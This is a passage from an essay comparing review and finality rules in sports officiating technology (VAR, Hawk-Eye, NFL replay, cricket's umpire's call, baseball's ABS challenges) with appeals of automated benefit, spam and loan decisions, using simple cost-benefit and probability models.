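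Most automated decisions about money are easy to reconstruct. An agency that used the wrong income can work out what it should have paid and pay the difference. A loan refusal is harder to reconstruct because nobody can observe whether the rejected applicant would have repaid. A reviewer can still check whether the lender had the applicant's correct income and followed its own policy.

Some consequences of a wrong decision are irreversible, as when a family loses its home after a benefit stops. In sport, irreversibility is a reason to leave the result alone, but for the family it is a reason to review the cut before it takes effect, or to keep paying during the review.

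A settled result also matters to people outside the dispute. At the 1998 Nagano Olympics, Sweden's ice hockey team fielded an ineligible player, and the rules required it to forfeit two matches. That would have dropped Sweden from second place to last in its group and changed the opponents of every team in the knockout round. The federation let the results stand, and CAS rejected a complaint by the Czechs, whom the breach had not affected directly. But Foster notes that the panel would have decided the other way if either team that lost to Sweden had complained. The disruption would have been just as great in that case, so the other teams' reliance on the table was enough to defeat a bystander's complaint but not a direct victim's.

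Few automated decisions have as many people depending on them as a tournament table. Restoring one claimant's benefit, for example, takes nothing from the others. Other people's reliance on a decision matters more when they compete for something scarce, such as a university place or a public housing unit, because a successful appeal may displace somebody who has already enrolled or moved in. A home seller also needs to know soon whether the buyer's loan has been approved. In these cases, a short deadline for review protects other people better than ruling out review.

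Reliance can also favour the person the decision is about. Someone who received a benefit in good faith has probably spent it, and finality protects them from an agency that wants to reopen an old decision and recover the money. An agency that invokes finality against late appeals has little excuse for ignoring it when it finds an old overpayment.

### Floods of claims and consent

The number of cases is a more serious concern than the constant interruptions that worried the Swiss court and the *Mendy* panel, because an appeal to CAS after the final whistle does not interrupt the game. A sport can limit that number without abolishing review, as baseball does by letting a team keep its challenge only if the challenge succeeds. Hasday imagines a similar rule for courts, in which a party could appeal from a human judge to a robot judge but would pay the other side's legal fees if it lost. This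 would discourage hopeless appeals, but it might also deter a claimant with a good case and no savings, while a company could treat the fees as an ordinary expense.

Evidence that review weakens officials' authority is mixed. At the 2019 Women's World Cup, Cameroon's players twice refused to restart a match against England after VAR decisions went against them. Madison takes this as a sign that players' deference to referees is more fragile than it seems. But Hasday cites a report that arguments over balls and strikes largely stopped in baseball's minor leagues once software made the calls. Players may accept correction more readily when they trust the measurement and nobody has to interpret it.

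An official who fears embarrassment may become timid after a reversal, but a program will not. The volume of cases, however, is a much bigger problem for software than for sport. Finality is often the only workable rule for decisions like spam filtering, because an email provider filters far more messages than its staff could ever read, and a filter that waited for a hearing would be useless. Spammers would also appeal, and every explanation would help them write a message that gets through.

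Many appeals may also have a single cause. If thousands of claimants complain about the same calculation, it may contain an error that affects them all, and correcting that error would remove most of the appeals. An agency that closes its appeal route to save work will not get this warning of errors.

Foster reads *Mendy* as treating referees' mistakes as a risk that players accept. Athletes do choose their sport, and their opponents run the same risk, but athletes' consent is limited. Mitten points out in *The Court of Arbitration for Sport and its Global Jurisprudence* that Olympic athletes have representatives but no collective veto. They must accept the eligibility rules and CAS arbitration if they want to compete.

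Athletes accept calls only from the official named in the rules. In a Paralympic case from 2000, a race referee ordered a rerun after a collision, although the rules left restarts to the starter. CAS declared the rerun invalid and restored the original result. By the same reasoning, putting up with caseworkers' mistakes does not mean that claimants accept decisions by a program that no statute authorises.

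People who watch or play sport may even want some error. In *Sporting Chances*, Jones and Levy (2018) studied resistance to automated officiating in football, baseball, golf and tennis, and identified six values that people attach to imperfect enforcement: drama, adversity, custom, integrity, humanity and dignity. Drama has no value to a benefits claimant who cannot pay the rent. Humanity and dignity matter to her, but they are reasons for letting her speak to a person, not for leaving a mistake in place. She also has no other welfare state to apply to, and a borrower who ticks a box accepting automated scoring usually has no chance to bargain over it, so the consent premise gives little support for finality in either case.

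### Errors that do not even out

Bad calls can be expected to even out over a long season only if the errors are random and each team receives many calls, and neither is guaranteed. Hasday cites research showing that umpires are less likely to call a third strike, which would end the batter's turn, and that they favour famous pitchers. A pitcher with five All-Star appearances had a 14.9% chance of having a pitch outside the strike zone called a strike, about a sixth higher than an ordinary pitcher's. Another study found that umpires favoured players of their own race. And an Olympic finalist who loses a medal to an error may never reach another final in which a call could go in her favour.

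The premise is weaker still for automated decisions. A person may face only a handful of important ones in a lifetime, and an overpayment to a stranger does not compensate someone whose benefit was wrongly stopped. Errors shared across decisions also tend to hit the same kind of person. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, averaged annual income, which raised false debts against people with irregular earnings. If the error is in a record that several institutions use, the same person may lose repeatedly.

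Hasday acknowledges the danger of relying on a single program. If Major League Baseball programs its robot umpire badly, the damage to the game will far exceed that from one umpire's mistake. He considers objections of this kind the strongest against robot umpires, although he does not accept them. Human umpires with slightly different strike zones at least make different mistakes. But the owner of a program can correct a shared error everywhere at once, if somebody finds it and the owner is willing to reopen old decisions.

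### Whether accuracy answers every objection

Hasday, who compares sport and automated judging more directly than most writers, argues that once people agree that a robot judge is more accurate than a human, no reasonable objection to it remains. He cites a study in which people thought robot judges less fair mainly because they expected them to be less accurate and thorough, and less because they felt a human judge would understand them or give them a voice. He also dismisses the complaint that robot umpires would take away the value of pitch framing, a catcher's skill at moving his wrist and body so that a ball looks like a strike, because he sees no reason to protect a talent for misleading officials.

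The argument depends on agreement about accuracy, which Hasday admits hardly ever exists in law. In his example of bail, developers measure whether a program predicts missed court dates and new arrests better than judges do. Critics reply that a defendant who missed court because of a medical emergency did not flee, and that arrests partly reflect where the police patrol. Baseball can compare an umpire's calls with a tracking system, but a benefits agency learns about many of its program's mistakes only because claimants appeal, so it cannot refuse those appeals on the assumption that the program is accurate.

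In an article that Armstrong (2025) posted for City St George's, University of London, the management scholar Feng Li argues that accuracy is not the same as legitimacy. Electronic line-calling replaced the human line judges at Wimbledon in 2025. When the system failed to register that a ball was out, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova had to replay a point she had clearly won. The players had no formal way to challenge the system. Li sees the same weakness in customer service bots and healthcare triage systems that offer no clear route to appeal. His example shows that a system with an excellent average record needs a procedure for when it fails. It does not refute Hasday, because it also involves an inaccurate result.

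Another approach, taken by Tabesh (2026) in *The World Cup’s VAR fights are a preview of every company’s AI*, is to separate measurement, such as whether a ball crossed a line, from judgement, such as whether a tackle was reckless. He would automate measurement and keep people involved in judgement. He adds that technology moves subjectivity instead of removing it, because somebody still has to choose the data, the acceptable error rate and the rules for stepping in. Many official decisions involve both measurement and judgement. A claimant's monthly income is a measurement, but whether she and her lodger live together as a couple is a judgement, and a reviewer needs different evidence for each.

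Madison uses VAR as a model for automated decisions generally, including credit scoring and content moderation. He thinks a system's justice depends partly on the community it serves, so football's answers may not suit a bank. He closes by asking of review, "Finality where, and by whom, and on what ground?" He would keep using and refining VAR with a human referee at the centre, but he concedes that this preference owes much to his own history with the game. Stanford CIS's *Before trying robot judges, let's learn from robot referees* quotes the law and technology scholar Ryan Calo on Jones and Levy's work. Calo also finds the parallel with sport imperfect, but he values it for showing what bothers people about machines that enforce rules perfectly.

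### What a review is worth

Several of the premises are claims about costs and benefits, and the economist and lawyer Steven Shavell supplied the standard way to weigh them. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), he argued that losing parties often know when a tribunal has made a mistake, and that allowing them to appeal puts that knowledge to use. Because the higher tribunal hears only some of the cases, appeals can reduce mistakes more cheaply than making every first decision more careful.

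A simple model in the same spirit needs five quantities. Let e be the chance that the first decision is wrong, d the chance that a review fixes a wrong decision, and f the chance that it spoils a right one. H is the harm of a wrong decision, and C is the full cost of the review to everyone involved. The review pays when

H × (e·d − (1 − e)·f) > C.

The expression in brackets is the share of reviews that turn a wrong decision into a right one, minus the share that do the opposite. Suppose d is 0.8 and f is 0.05. If e is 0.1, the bracket equals 0.08 − 0.045 = 0.035, so H must be more than about 29 times C. If e is 0.3, the bracket equals 0.24 − 0.035 = 0.205, so H only has to be more than about 5 times C. When e is below about 6%, reviewers spoil more decisions than they fix, so review does harm even if C is zero.

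The quality of the reviewer matters as much as the error rate. If e is 8%, Hasday's figure for umpires, a reviewer of this quality is worth using only if H is more than about 56 times C, compared with 12.5 times for a perfect reviewer. People who argue that the referee saw best are therefore claiming that d is low and f is high, while those who fear a flood are making a claim about C.

Shavell's own calculations use the chance of reversal and count each reversal as a benefit on average, without a separate term for reversals that make things worse. Justice Jackson's warning that a reversal does not prove the new result more just is a reason to take f into account. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) also shows how a preliminary check can save money. In its example, a full appeal costs $100,000, a preliminary check costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. The check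 reveals whether the chance of reversal is 10% or 90%. If a case starts with a 15% chance, the expected benefit of a full appeal is $37,500, and neither the appeal nor the check is worthwhile. At 25%, going straight to a full appeal still costs more than its expected benefit, but the check is worthwhile. It sends 18.75% of such cases on to an appeal worth $125,000 after the cost of the appeal, so the average gain per case checked is about $23,400, which exceeds the check's $20,000 cost.

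Appellants do not pay the court's expenses or, in Shavell's account, the other side's, so they have a reason to appeal too often. About three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail. A claimant living on benefits may instead appeal too rarely, because having to spend even a little time or money can stop an appeal that would be worth far more.

The simple model assumes that all wrong results do equal harm. Suppose instead that wrongly stopping a benefit does five times as much harm as wrongly paying one. When e is 0.1, review is then worthwhile if the harm of a wrongful cut exceeds about 14 times C, instead of 29, because a reviewer who restores a benefit by mistake does less damage. The model also leaves out dignity. A claimant may reasonably want someone to hear her and give reasons even if the answer stays the same, but the model counts such a hearing only as a cost.

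Finally, the model omits deterrence. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) describes adjudicators who would like to depart from the correct decision but want to avoid an appeal. They stop short of the point where the loser would gain more from an appeal than it costs. Cheaper appeals therefore push first decisions closer to the correct one, even if few people appeal. The effect is weaker if only one side can appeal, as with Social Security benefits, because nobody challenges decisions that are too generous. Random checks would catch those too, but an agency has to carry them out and pay for them.

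In *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*, Hübert (2019) shows that appeals can also make first decisions worse. In his model, an unbiased judge who strongly dislikes reversals favours the party with more resources, and the prospect of an appeal can lead judges to put in less effort. Software does not fear reversal, so appeals can deter careless automation only if the people who buy, configure and maintain the program learn about its mistakes and bear some of the consequences.

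### A spam filter, a benefit cut-off and a loan refusal

The premises apply very differently to three common automated decisions.

| Reason for finality | Spam filter | Benefit cut-off | Loan refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decider was better placed | Partly: the provider can compare traffic across many accounts, but the recipient knows which messages she wanted | Rarely: the claimant often has documents that the agency lacks | Partly: the lender has data on many borrowers, but the applicant can spot errors in her own file |
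| Nobody can reconstruct the result | No, if the message is still in a folder | No for the payment; yes for an eviction that follows | Partly: nobody can observe whether she would have repaid |
| Others rely on the result | Hardly | Hardly | Sometimes, as when a home seller is waiting |
| Review would bring floods or gaming | Yes | To some extent | To some extent |
| The person consented | The recipient can change provider; the sender had no say | No | Weakly: other lenders exist but may use the same data |
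| Errors even out | Perhaps for a recipient; not for a sender on a blocklist | No | No, if the same false record causes each refusal |

For a single unwanted newsletter, H is a few cents and an employee's time costs far more, so no plausible error rate justifies a formal appeal. The provider can instead reduce C to almost zero by letting the recipient release the message from the spam folder herself. A small business whose every email goes to spam has much more at stake, so the provider has good reason to offer it a proper review, while withholding details that would help spammers.

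In the benefit case, suppose a wrongful cut does $3,000 of harm and a review costs $300. With the same d and f, the review is worth its cost once e exceeds about 18%. The relevant e is the error rate among the cases under review, which may be much higher than the agency's overall rate. If the reviewer finds an error that also affected a thousand other claimants, that can justify an investigation far too expensive for one person's $3,000, but only if the agency applies the correction to all of them.

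A refused borrower may need one of two reviews. If her file contains somebody else's default, the entry is easy to check and a reviewer is likely to get it right, so d is high and f is low. The harm may also be large, because other lenders will probably refuse her for the same reason. If the file is correct and she disagrees with the lender's view of the risk, a second employee has no better evidence of whether she would repay, and may replace a sound prediction with a worse one. The lender therefore has a reasonable argument for letting its judgement of risk stand, but not for refusing to check the record.

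## How sure technology must be before it overturns a call

A reviewer may study all the evidence and still be unsure whether a decision was right. The threshold for overturning determines whether the decision then stands. It combines a presumption, which decides the outcome when the evidence is evenly balanced, with a measure of doubt, which sets how strong the evidence must be to defeat the presumption. Most sports presume that the official was right, but they measure doubt in different ways, and tennis accepts a machine's reading however close the ball was to the line.

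### Clear errors and marginal balls

Football's video assistant referee may help the referee only with a "clear and obvious error" or a "serious missed incident". IFAB's *Laws of the Game 2026/27* (2026), football's current rulebook, requires the referee to decide first, as if there were no video assistant. He cannot give "no decision" and leave a hard case to the video assistant, so there is always a first decision to presume right, even if it was only to let play continue. The assistant can recommend a review, but only the referee can start one, and he keeps his decision unless the footage clearly shows that it was a clear and obvious error. He can usually rely on the assistant for facts, such as where a foul happened, but he normally goes to the screen himself for judgements, such as the force of a tackle.

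The second ground, a missed incident, covers what the officials did not see. *This is not a penalty!* (Collins, 2020) quotes a television commentator who thought referees would appreciate help at set pieces because they cannot see everything in the penalty area.

Video review cannot correct even an obvious error unless it involves a reviewable incident. These incidents are goals, penalties, red cards, mistaken identity and, if the competition chooses, corner kicks. Under IFAB's *Law changes 2026/27* (2026), video review can now correct a red card that followed a clearly wrong second yellow, and a card shown to a player of the wrong team. It can also correct a corner kick that the referee should not have given, but only if the referee can change the decision at once, without delaying the restart.

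Under the change to second yellow cards, video review can reverse a wrongful sending-off for a second caution, but it cannot send off a player whose second caution the referee missed. Adom Online's *Wider VAR scope and more countdowns for World Cup* reports that, over two seasons, a Premier League panel counted 17 players wrongly sent off for two cautions, and that it counted seven missed second yellows in 2025–26. Missed second yellows remain outside video review because officials would otherwise have to check every challenge by a player who already had a card.

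American football's National Football League (NFL) has used an even stricter standard. In 2009, its rules allowed a referee to reverse a call only on "indisputable visual evidence" that it was wrong. Later rulebooks require "clear and obvious" visual evidence, which sounds milder, but the original call still stands if the video leaves real doubt.

In cricket, whether technology overturns a "leg before wicket" decision depends partly on how much of the ball would have hit the stumps, the three sticks the batsman is defending. The batsman is out under this rule if, subject to some other conditions, his leg stops a ball that would have hit them. Ball-tracking software projects the path the ball would have taken. If the projection misses the stumps, the batsman is not out. If at least half the ball would have hit them, that part of the test goes against him. If some of the ball but less than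 half would have hit them, the result is "umpire's call" and the original decision stands, whether it was out or not out, so two identical deliveries can have opposite results.

Measurement error explains only part of this zone. A cricket ball is about 72 mm across, so the zone is about 36 mm wide at each side of the stumps. Paul Hawkins, director of the company behind the Hawk-Eye tracking system, said in 2006 that its projections were accurate to within 5 mm in most cases, and within 20 mm even when the ball hit the pad soon after bouncing. The zone is also lopsided. A projection that misses the stumps by 1 mm overturns an "out" decision, although the ball might easily have hit, while one that overlaps the stumps by 30 mm does not overturn a "not out".

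Cricket's traditions also help explain how sure the technology must be before it overturns an umpire's call. Umpires have long given the batsman the benefit of the doubt, and they rarely gave him out if he was well forward when the ball struck him. If the software's projections had replaced their judgement, many more batsmen would have been out and matches would have been shorter.

| System | What stands if doubt remains | How the rules measure doubt |
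|---|---|---|
| Football, video assistant | The referee's decision, including a decision to let play continue | In words: a "clear and obvious error", and only for listed incidents |
| NFL replay | The ruling on the field | In words: "indisputable", later "clear and obvious", visual evidence |
| Cricket, leg before wicket | The umpire's decision | As a distance: less than half the ball projected to hit |
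| Tennis, ball-tracking | The machine's reading | No margin: a ball 1 mm in is in |

### Berman's case against the high threshold

In 2009 the law professor Joseph Blocher asked on a blog why officials do not review replays *de novo*, that is, afresh and with no deference to the first decision. He was responding to Oldfather and Fernholz's *Instant Replay in the NFL* (2009), which had discussed the league's strict standard approvingly. Blackman's *The Jurisprudence of Sports and Standards of Appellate Review for Instant Replay* (2011) traces how other bloggers took up the question. It also reproduces the draft abstract of the fullest answer, the legal theorist Mitchell Berman's *Replay* (2011). Berman concluded that the case for requiring "indisputable" evidence probably rests on mistaken premises.

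Berman set out the core of his argument in a short piece for Slate in December 2009. A court hearing a contract dispute normally finds for whichever side is more likely to be right, because on reasonable assumptions that rule produces the fewest mistakes. Criminal courts demand much more before they convict, on the principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A strict replay standard would make sense if it were also better to leave ten wrong calls in place than to reverse one right call. Berman found that idea silly, since leagues introduced replay to reduce errors.

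A little algebra shows how much the strict standard assumes. Let p be the chance that the first call was wrong, A the harm of reversing a correct call and B the harm of leaving a wrong one. A reviewer who wants to do the least harm should reverse the call when

p > A / (A + B).

If reversing a correct call does as much harm as leaving a wrong one, the threshold for overturning a call is a 50% chance that it was wrong. If a wrongful reversal does ten times as much harm, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. A threshold of 95% makes sense only if a wrongful reversal does 19 times as much harm.

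The threshold can also fall below 50%. In the last section's example, wrongly stopping a benefit did five times as much harm as wrongly paying one. If an agency has stopped a benefit, A is 1 and B is 5, so a reviewer should restore the payments once the chance that the agency was wrong exceeds one in six. An agency that demanded "clear and obvious" proof from the claimant would be treating a wrongful payment as much worse than a wrongful stop.

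Berman then considered the reasons for deferring to the official on the field. Appeal courts defer when the law leaves a decision to the first judge's discretion, but the NFL did not allow replay for judgement calls such as holding. A trial judge is often better placed than an appeal court to find the facts, whereas a replay official with several camera angles in slow motion usually sees more than the referee. Deference may not protect respect for officials either, since viewers at home can see the mistake anyway, and Berman thought that referees ignoring an impossibly strict standard might invite more contempt than the original error did.

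A high threshold does little to prevent delay, which is a more practical worry. Dorf (2015), in *The Evidentiary Threshold for Instant Replay Reversal is Too High*, points out that officials cannot know how strong the video evidence is until they have watched it, so a strict standard does not stop them from looking. It can even lengthen a review, because an official who quickly concludes that a call was probably wrong must keep checking other angles until he is certain. Dorf would let officials overturn a call on "clear and convincing" evidence, or perhaps whenever it was more likely wrong than right.

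The law professor Steve Calandrillo and his co-author Joseph Davison go further and would have replay officials adopt the most accurate answer. In *Standards of Review in Law and Sports* (2017), they complain that leagues demand overwhelming evidence to reverse a call but none to uphold it. The referee decided in a split second what had most likely happened, yet on review that guess is treated as nearly certain. They cite a pass ruled incomplete in the 2016 Super Bowl. Both television announcers and the officiating expert Mike Carey thought the receiver had caught it, but the ruling stood, and two plays later Denver forced Carolina's quarterback to fumble.

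Someone who values sport as entertainment can argue that a wrongful reversal does more harm than a wrong call left alone. Purple Motes' *sports rules for reviewing audio-visual evidence* argues that excitement depends on spectators' absorption in the game, which reversals interrupt. People also tend to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, so overturning a touchdown takes more pleasure from one team's fans than it gives to the other's. Berman also considered this effect, and thought it mattered more the more a sport is valued as entertainment. It might justify a threshold somewhat above 50%. If a wrongful reversal does 1.5 times as much harm as a wrong call left alone, the threshold is 60%, which is still far below what "indisputable" requires.

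A better reason to defer to the original call is that extra footage does not improve every kind of decision. IFAB tells video officials to use slow motion only for facts, such as the point of contact, and to judge the intensity of a foul at normal speed. The claim that the reviewer sees more is therefore stronger when the question is whether a foot was on a line than when it is whether a tackle was reckless. The New Republic's *Football, Instant Replay, and Arbitrariness* offers a related explanation for the NFL's standard, that many calls are partly arbitrary. If two answers are equally defensible, replacing one with the other takes time without correcting an error.

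Berman also noted that when an NFL referee leaves a call in place, he announces either that it is "confirmed", meaning the video showed it was right, or that it "stands", meaning the evidence was too weak to decide. Berman suggested that criminal courts adopt two similar verdicts for acquittals. A claimant who loses an appeal would also benefit from knowing which applied, because a decision that only "stands" might change if she found one more document.

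### How a millimetre becomes a probability

Referees and replay officials have to estimate their own confidence, but the makers of a measuring system can test how far its readings usually are from the truth. *You cannot be serious!* (2008), by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, examined Hawk-Eye, which calculates the ball's path from imperfect data collected by several cameras. It then shows where the ball landed in a smooth animation that looks like a recording. Collins and Evans wanted broadcasters to show viewers the uncertainty in such measurements.

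Collins and Evans's main example was the 2007 Wimbledon final. Rafael Nadal hit a shot that Roger Federer, and apparently the umpire, thought was out. Hawk-Eye called it in by 1 mm, which gave Nadal a break point, and he won it. At the time, Hawk-Eye's website listed its average error as 3.6 mm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 4.5 mm, and about one reading in 20 would be wrong by more than 9 mm. Collins and Evans stressed that these were "as if" figures, since the company had not published the real distribution.

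Hawk-Eye has since claimed a smaller error. The Mary Sue's *Hawk-Eye,The Line-Calling Sports Camera, Might Not Be As Accurate* quotes an article in The Conversation that attributes both the 3.6 mm figure and a later average of 2.2 mm to the company. If the errors are normally distributed, their average size is about 0.8 standard deviations, so 2.2 mm implies a standard deviation of about 2.8 mm.

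Suppose also that, before the measurement, a ball landing this close to the line was as likely to be in as out. If Hawk-Eye measures the ball 1 mm out, and the standard deviation is 2.8 mm, the reading is about 0.36 standard deviations beyond the edge. The ball was then truly out about 64% of the time, so Hawk-Eye's call is wrong in more than a third of such cases. At 5 mm, the reading is about 1.8 standard deviations beyond the edge, and the ball was out about 96% of the time.

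The same arithmetic can convert a legal standard of proof into a distance. Calandrillo and Davison mention an American judge who asked his colleagues how certain "beyond a reasonable doubt" was. Their answers ranged from 76% to 95%. On these assumptions, a tennis official using the lowest answer would reverse an "in" call once the ball measured 2 mm out, while one using the highest would wait until it measured 4.6 mm out. Two referees who both say they apply a "clear and obvious" standard may differ just as widely without knowing it.

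The calculation so far leaves out the line judge, who also saw the ball. Suppose line judges get 70% of balls this close right, and their mistakes are unrelated to Hawk-Eye's. If the line judge calls the ball in and Hawk-Eye measures it 1 mm out, the chance that it was out falls from 64% to about 43%, so accuracy alone is reason enough to let the human call stand. At 5 mm out the chance is still about 92%, so Hawk-Eye should overturn the call. In and out are equally likely at about 1.5 mm.

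The most accurate answer is therefore not always the machine's. A narrow version of umpire's call can reduce errors if the official has information that the machine lacks. The margin within which the official's call stands should depend on how good the official is. In an AI-assisted benefit decision, a caseworker who has read the claimant's payslips adds evidence. If she has read only the program's score, her agreement with it adds no evidence, and a presumption in favour of her decision would count the score twice.

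The 2.2 mm figure is also an average over many shots. Collins and Evans expected the error to be largest along the path of a fast ball, which is the direction that matters most at the baseline. The International Tennis Federation told them that a system could call a ball in when it was 4 mm out and still pass the federation's test, as long as its reading was within 10 mm of the truth. Only about a tenth of the roughly 100 bounces in a test landed within 5 mm of the line, so the federation had few examples of the calls players were most likely to dispute.

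A systematic error repeats in the same direction, unlike a random error, which can go either way. Hawk-Eye's makers argued that people tend to call some fast balls out when they are in, because the ball flattens and skids off the line and appears to rise from beyond it. Collins and Evans proposed programming the machines to reproduce such tendencies while reducing random error. In their view, a ball that every human would call out should stay out, because otherwise tennis with Hawk-Eye becomes a slightly different game from tennis without it.

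The first half of this principle, keeping to the old pattern of calls, makes some sense for a game whose players have long been used to that pattern, but it would be a poor rule for public decisions. If caseworkers had always been too harsh on people with irregular earnings, an agency would have no reason to build the same harshness into its software, because the statute fixes who is entitled. The second half, telling people how confident the machine is, suits both settings much better.

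Hawk-Eye's makers disputed the analysis, and Cardiff University hosts some of the correspondence. In a later article, Collins and Evans argued that cricket uses the technology well and tennis badly. Cricket shows the projection and keeps a zone in which the umpire's judgement counts, whereas tennis treats a 1 mm reading as final.

### Three points without a line judge

At Wimbledon in 2025, the ball-tracking system made the initial calls instead of reviewing them. It made no call on the point that Pavlyuchenkova had to replay, described in the previous section. Fendrich (2025), in *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system*, reports that somebody had switched the system off by accident and that it stayed off for three points before anyone noticed. Operators normally shut it down between matches.

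On the third of those points, Pavlyuchenkova was one point from a 5–4 lead in the first set when a shot by her opponent, Sonay Kartal, landed beyond the baseline but was not called out. The umpire, Nico Helwerth, stopped the match and ordered the replay. Kartal won the game, but Pavlyuchenkova won the set and the match.

Helwerth had the power to call the ball himself, and Sally Bolton, the club's chief executive, said he had done so on the previous two points. She assumed he felt he had not seen this one properly. But Pavlyuchenkova said he told her afterwards that he thought it was out. If so, a replay was a poor remedy, because it treated the evidence as evenly balanced when the ball was probably out, and gave Kartal another chance at a point she had probably lost.

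The club blamed human error, including by two officials who should have told Helwerth that the system was down. Within hours it removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking, and said the error could not happen again. That change addresses the particular cause, but it does not help an umpire who has become used to leaving line calls to the machine and whose cameras fail for some other reason. Football's rule that the referee must always decide first is partly a precaution against this, since IFAB warns that withholding decisions would cause significant problems if the technology failed.

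### Matching the remedy to the fault

A wrong measurement is the easiest error to correct if independent evidence survives. Bourne (2025) recalls in *Fault or Future?* another Wimbledon match that year, in which the system announced a "fault" in the middle of a rally involving Taylor Fritz, and the players had to replay the point. A replay made sense because the false call had interrupted play and nobody could know who would have won the rally. If a wrong reading comes after the point is over, a reviewer with better footage can correct the result. If a badly calibrated camera caused the error, reviewers should also check that camera's earlier readings.

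When the measurement is missing, someone else has to decide from whatever other evidence exists. The system must also signal that it has failed. In a 2020 Premier League match between Aston Villa and Sheffield United, goal-line technology failed to register a goal because something had obstructed it. The referee received no alert, so he could not tell whether the ball had stayed out or the system had failed to detect it, and he did not award the goal.

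Reviewers can also mistake missing evidence for evidence that nothing happened. In a University of Nottingham blog post, adam (2013) describes the dismissal of the England batsman Jonathan Trott in a match against Australia. A batsman who hits the ball with his bat before it strikes his leg cannot be out leg before wicket. Trott and the on-field umpire both seemed convinced that he had hit it. The off-field umpire still gave him out, while Hot Spot, a heat-sensitive camera that can show contact with the bat, was unavailable because of operator error. Dorf describes a similar gap in the 2015 American college basketball final between Duke and Wisconsin. The referees could not tell from their replays who had last touched a ball that went out of play, so they left it with Duke, but television viewers saw an angle that showed it coming off a Duke player's finger. Showing the referees every available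 recording would have helped more than changing the threshold for overturning a call.

Some disputes are about the rule the machine applies. Collins and Evans point out that tennis balls are furry and that nobody can paint a line on grass with an edge accurate to a millimetre. The machine, however, compares a perfectly round virtual ball with a perfectly straight virtual line. In Dubai in 2007, Nadal, his opponent Mikhail Youzhny and the umpire all looked at a mark on the court and thought the ball was out, but Hawk-Eye ruled it in, and that ruling was binding. The reading may have been wrong. But if the sport defines "in" as whatever the virtual model shows, the mark is irrelevant, just as a cricket ball that brushes the stumps without dislodging the small sticks on top has not broken the wicket. A more precise camera would not settle which definition applies, so the sport's governing body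 has to choose one, preferably before the match.

Before the 2026 World Cup, IFAB (2026) clarified when video officials can act on a foul that an attacker commits before the ball is in play at a corner or free kick. The referee can review a clear offence of this kind if it directly affected a goal, a penalty or a card. If he confirms the offence, he takes any disciplinary action and has the kick retaken, which returns both teams to the position they were in before the foul.

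The same three faults occur in benefit decisions. An agency may have recorded the wrong income, received no income data for a month and entered zero, or counted a loan from a relative as income. It can correct the wrong figure from a payslip. It should ask the claimant about the missing month instead of assuming she earned nothing. Only a ruling on the meaning of "income" can settle whether the loan counts.

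### The early whistle

A review can also fail because the on-field official stopped play too soon, as with Senegal's disallowed goal in the Africa Cup of Nations final. Abdoulaye Seck headed the ball against a post, and the referee blew for a foul by Seck just before Ismaïla Sarr headed in the rebound. Wilson thinks a video review would probably have upheld the foul, but even if it had cleared Seck, the goal could not have been restored because play had stopped before Sarr scored.

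The rule is sensible because defenders and goalkeepers may stop when they hear a whistle, so nobody can know whether Sarr would have scored against players who were still trying. The difficulty is that a referee who lets play continue after a foul can cancel the goal a few seconds later, but no review can recreate an attack he stopped for a foul that never happened.

Football officials therefore sometimes delay a flag or whistle. IFAB permits this only in a very clear attacking situation, when a player is about to score or has a clear run towards the opponents' penalty area. An assistant referee who has delayed a flag must raise it if the attack ends in a goal, a penalty, a free kick, a corner or a throw-in to the attacking team, or if that team keeps the ball after the initial attack is over. The delay allows the video assistant to check a complete sequence of play. A loose ball in front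 of goal, as in Rabat, looks like the kind of situation the rule is meant to cover, although the referee had very little time to recognise it.

IFAB limits waiting because players may collide or injure themselves in a passage of play that will not count, and because most cards for offences during that passage remain valid even if the referee later cancels everything else. Once play has stopped and restarted, the referee can review only mistaken identity and a few serious offences such as violent conduct.

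American football has the same problem whenever a player loses the ball. If a quarterback's arm was moving forward, the pass is incomplete and the play is over; otherwise it is a fumble, and either team may pick the ball up and run. An article from Villanova University describes a play on which replay clearly showed the quarterback Kirk Cousins's arm moving forward, so the referees could reverse the call to an incomplete pass. It contrasts this with a game in which, according to the article, a premature whistle deprived the Tampa Bay Buccaneers of a win over the Tennessee Titans. Tennessee led by four points with under four minutes left and tried a trick play from a field-goal formation. The Buccaneers' defence anticipated it, but the officials stopped the play. The article proposes an official policy of letting such plays continue.

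When officials let a play run because they are unsure, they have not yet formed a view that deserves deference. If the rules still treat the result as a ruling on the field that only clear and obvious evidence can overturn, a choice meant just to keep both outcomes possible will decide the close cases. The replay official should therefore decide such plays afresh. Similarly, if a benefits agency suspends a payment while it checks a fraud warning, whoever reviews the case should not count the suspension as evidence against the claimant.

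## Limited challenges and what overturn rates show

A threshold for overturning a decision matters only after someone requests a review, and sports often limit how many reviews players may request. In 2026 Major League Baseball (MLB) introduced its Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) challenge system, which gives each team two challenges per game. Only failed challenges count toward that limit.

The limit exists because reviews interrupt play. A baseball challenge takes about 15 to 20 seconds, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*. Without a limit, a team would challenge every close call that went against it, even when it expected to lose the challenge.

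Letting a successful challenger keep the challenge is partly a matter of fairness, because the umpire made the mistake. A team that gets three bad calls should not have to accept the third because it used its challenges to correct the first two. The rule also rightly limits only failed challenges. Two teams can lose at most four in total over nine innings, but they can correct any number of errors. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, which covers the season up to June, lists three times that one team made nine challenges in a game.

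### Baseball's rules and the machine's zone

When a batter does not swing, the umpire calls a strike if the pitch passed through the strike zone and a ball if it did not. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, a page on MLB's statistics site, only the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge these calls, without involving the manager or coaches. A team that has used up its challenges gets a new one for each extra inning. Nobody can challenge when a position player, who normally plays elsewhere on the field, is pitching.

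The machine's zone is 17 inches wide, like home plate. Its top is at 53.5% of the batter's height and its bottom at 27%, so for a player six feet tall it runs from about 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. Hawk-Eye cameras track the pitch, and the system checks the ball's position as it crosses the middle of the plate.

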